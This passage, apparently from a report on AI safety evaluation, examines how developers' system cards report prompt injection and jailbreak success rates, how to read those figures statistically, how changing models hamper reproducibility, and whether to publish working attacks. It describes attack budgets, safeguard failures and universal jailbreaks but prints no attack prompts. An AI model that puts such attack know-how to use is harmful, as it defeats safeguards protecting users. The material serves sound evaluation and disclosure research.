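
Stopping old attacks still has some value because attackers then cannot reuse them. The protection this gives depends on how much effort a new attack takes, which is why the query counts matter. Google also left out the guardrails that it places around Gemini in its products, so users of those products may face a lower risk than the results suggest.

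### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The cards are becoming more detailed, but developers still measure different things.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gives prompt injection results by type of software, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, so the coding result alone would have misled a company whose agent operates a desktop.

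The last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have covered as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios and could easily be chance. Developers can make the sample size and uncertainty clear by reporting the number of scenarios and a margin of error with each rate.

Later Anthropic cards cover more kinds of attacker and more of the deployed product. The Claude Sonnet 5 card has separate sections on outside red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. For the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic compared how the model handled harmful requests on Claude.ai and through the developer interface. It found that safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of them, so a company that builds a product without those instructions should expect weaker results.

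A ranking is less informative than a failure rate, because the best model on a benchmark may still fail often. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, and applied its assessment "by extension" to Fable 5. But a result for Mythos 5 doesn't measure the extra safeguards around Fable 5.

OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 include the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found. These jailbreaks are strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, but the results don't include a success rate after 15 or 200 attempts. Google's 2025 study reports success rates and query counts, but it tested a model without its product guardrails. Readers cannot rank the three companies from these figures because the attackers had different knowledge, budgets and obstacles.

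#### What two headline figures leave out

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's card, that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. It also reports that in a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. That is higher than the Gray Swan figure, so these figures don't show that Opus 5 is safer in a browser than elsewhere. The 2.3 per cent limit applies only to similar scenarios and attackers with the same budget.

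The 2.0 per cent figure also doesn't show what a more persistent attacker could do. If every scenario is equally hard and each attempt is independent, an attempt has about a 0.13 per cent chance of success, and at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 24 per cent of scenarios. If 2 per cent of scenarios are easy and the rest are impossible, the success rate would still be 2 per cent after 200 attempts. Results for different numbers of attempts would help to distinguish these cases.

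A reader also can't tell from the two rates why Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 may resist attacks better in general, or the attacks may have suited the older model. The answer depends on whether the attackers could adapt to Opus 5.

The next Anthropic models were even more robust to prompt injection, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it was not a problem one solves and moves on from.

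### Testing systems that keep changing

Many commercial models change without notice, and Rando and colleagues argue that this makes results nearly impossible to reproduce. A researcher whose result differs from an earlier one cannot tell whether the earlier test was wrong or the company has since changed the model or a filter around it. Companies often have good reasons for such changes, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute broke them.

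Testers can reduce the effect of model changes by running every version of an experiment at the same time. Zhang and colleagues first tested ECSO with the disguised and the plain requests on different days. On four combinations of model and attack, the results differed by 33 to 60 percentage points. When they repeated both tests in a single session, the differences were 23 to 49 points. Their main finding held, but some of the original difference may have come from changes in the models. Testers can also save every reply. Zhang and colleagues used stored replies to separate the filter's refusals from the model's without querying the models again.

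Rando and colleagues think researchers should state whether they are studying a real product or attacks in general. For studying attacks in general, they recommend small, precisely defined problems. They acknowledge the objection that today's problems are messier because researchers have moved from artificial exercises to real systems. Both kinds of work are useful, but a study of a product needs to give a date and describe the safeguards, because its results may soon be out of date.

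### Whether to publish attacks

Independent checking is much easier when researchers publish their code. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined in 2018 as testing them. Written descriptions are often incomplete, and small differences between the rebuilt defence and the original can change the result. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask inventors of defences to release both the code and the exact model they tested.

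Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences and offered them the code for their attacks or the altered pictures. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for every attack.

Publishing an attack is riskier with language models because a jailbreak is often text that anyone can copy. A published attack can also outlast the model it was written for, as the DeepSeek jailbreak did.

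Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attack, but argue that keeping the results secret would be more dangerous because, without public testing tools, companies would deploy defences that only appear to work. This is a good argument for publishing the results and the method, though not necessarily every prompt that worked. Their paper prints a few examples, some of them shortened. They also explained the purpose and scope of their competition to the companies whose models it used.

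Other evaluators tell the developer first and wait for a fix, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did before publishing their method for extracting part of a commercial model. Developers also give private access to selected outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and publish a summary of the findings. These arrangements prevent working attacks from circulating, but the public has to trust the testers. Evaluators can withhold the prompts but still make their results easier to check by publishing the threat model, the budget, the judge's instructions and the number of successes in each category.

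Delaying publication of a jailbreak until developers fix it does little to protect open-weight models, because developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. The case for withholding a working jailbreak is therefore strongest for these models. But companies that run their own copies also have to provide their own safeguards, and they cannot test those safeguards properly against attacks they have never seen.
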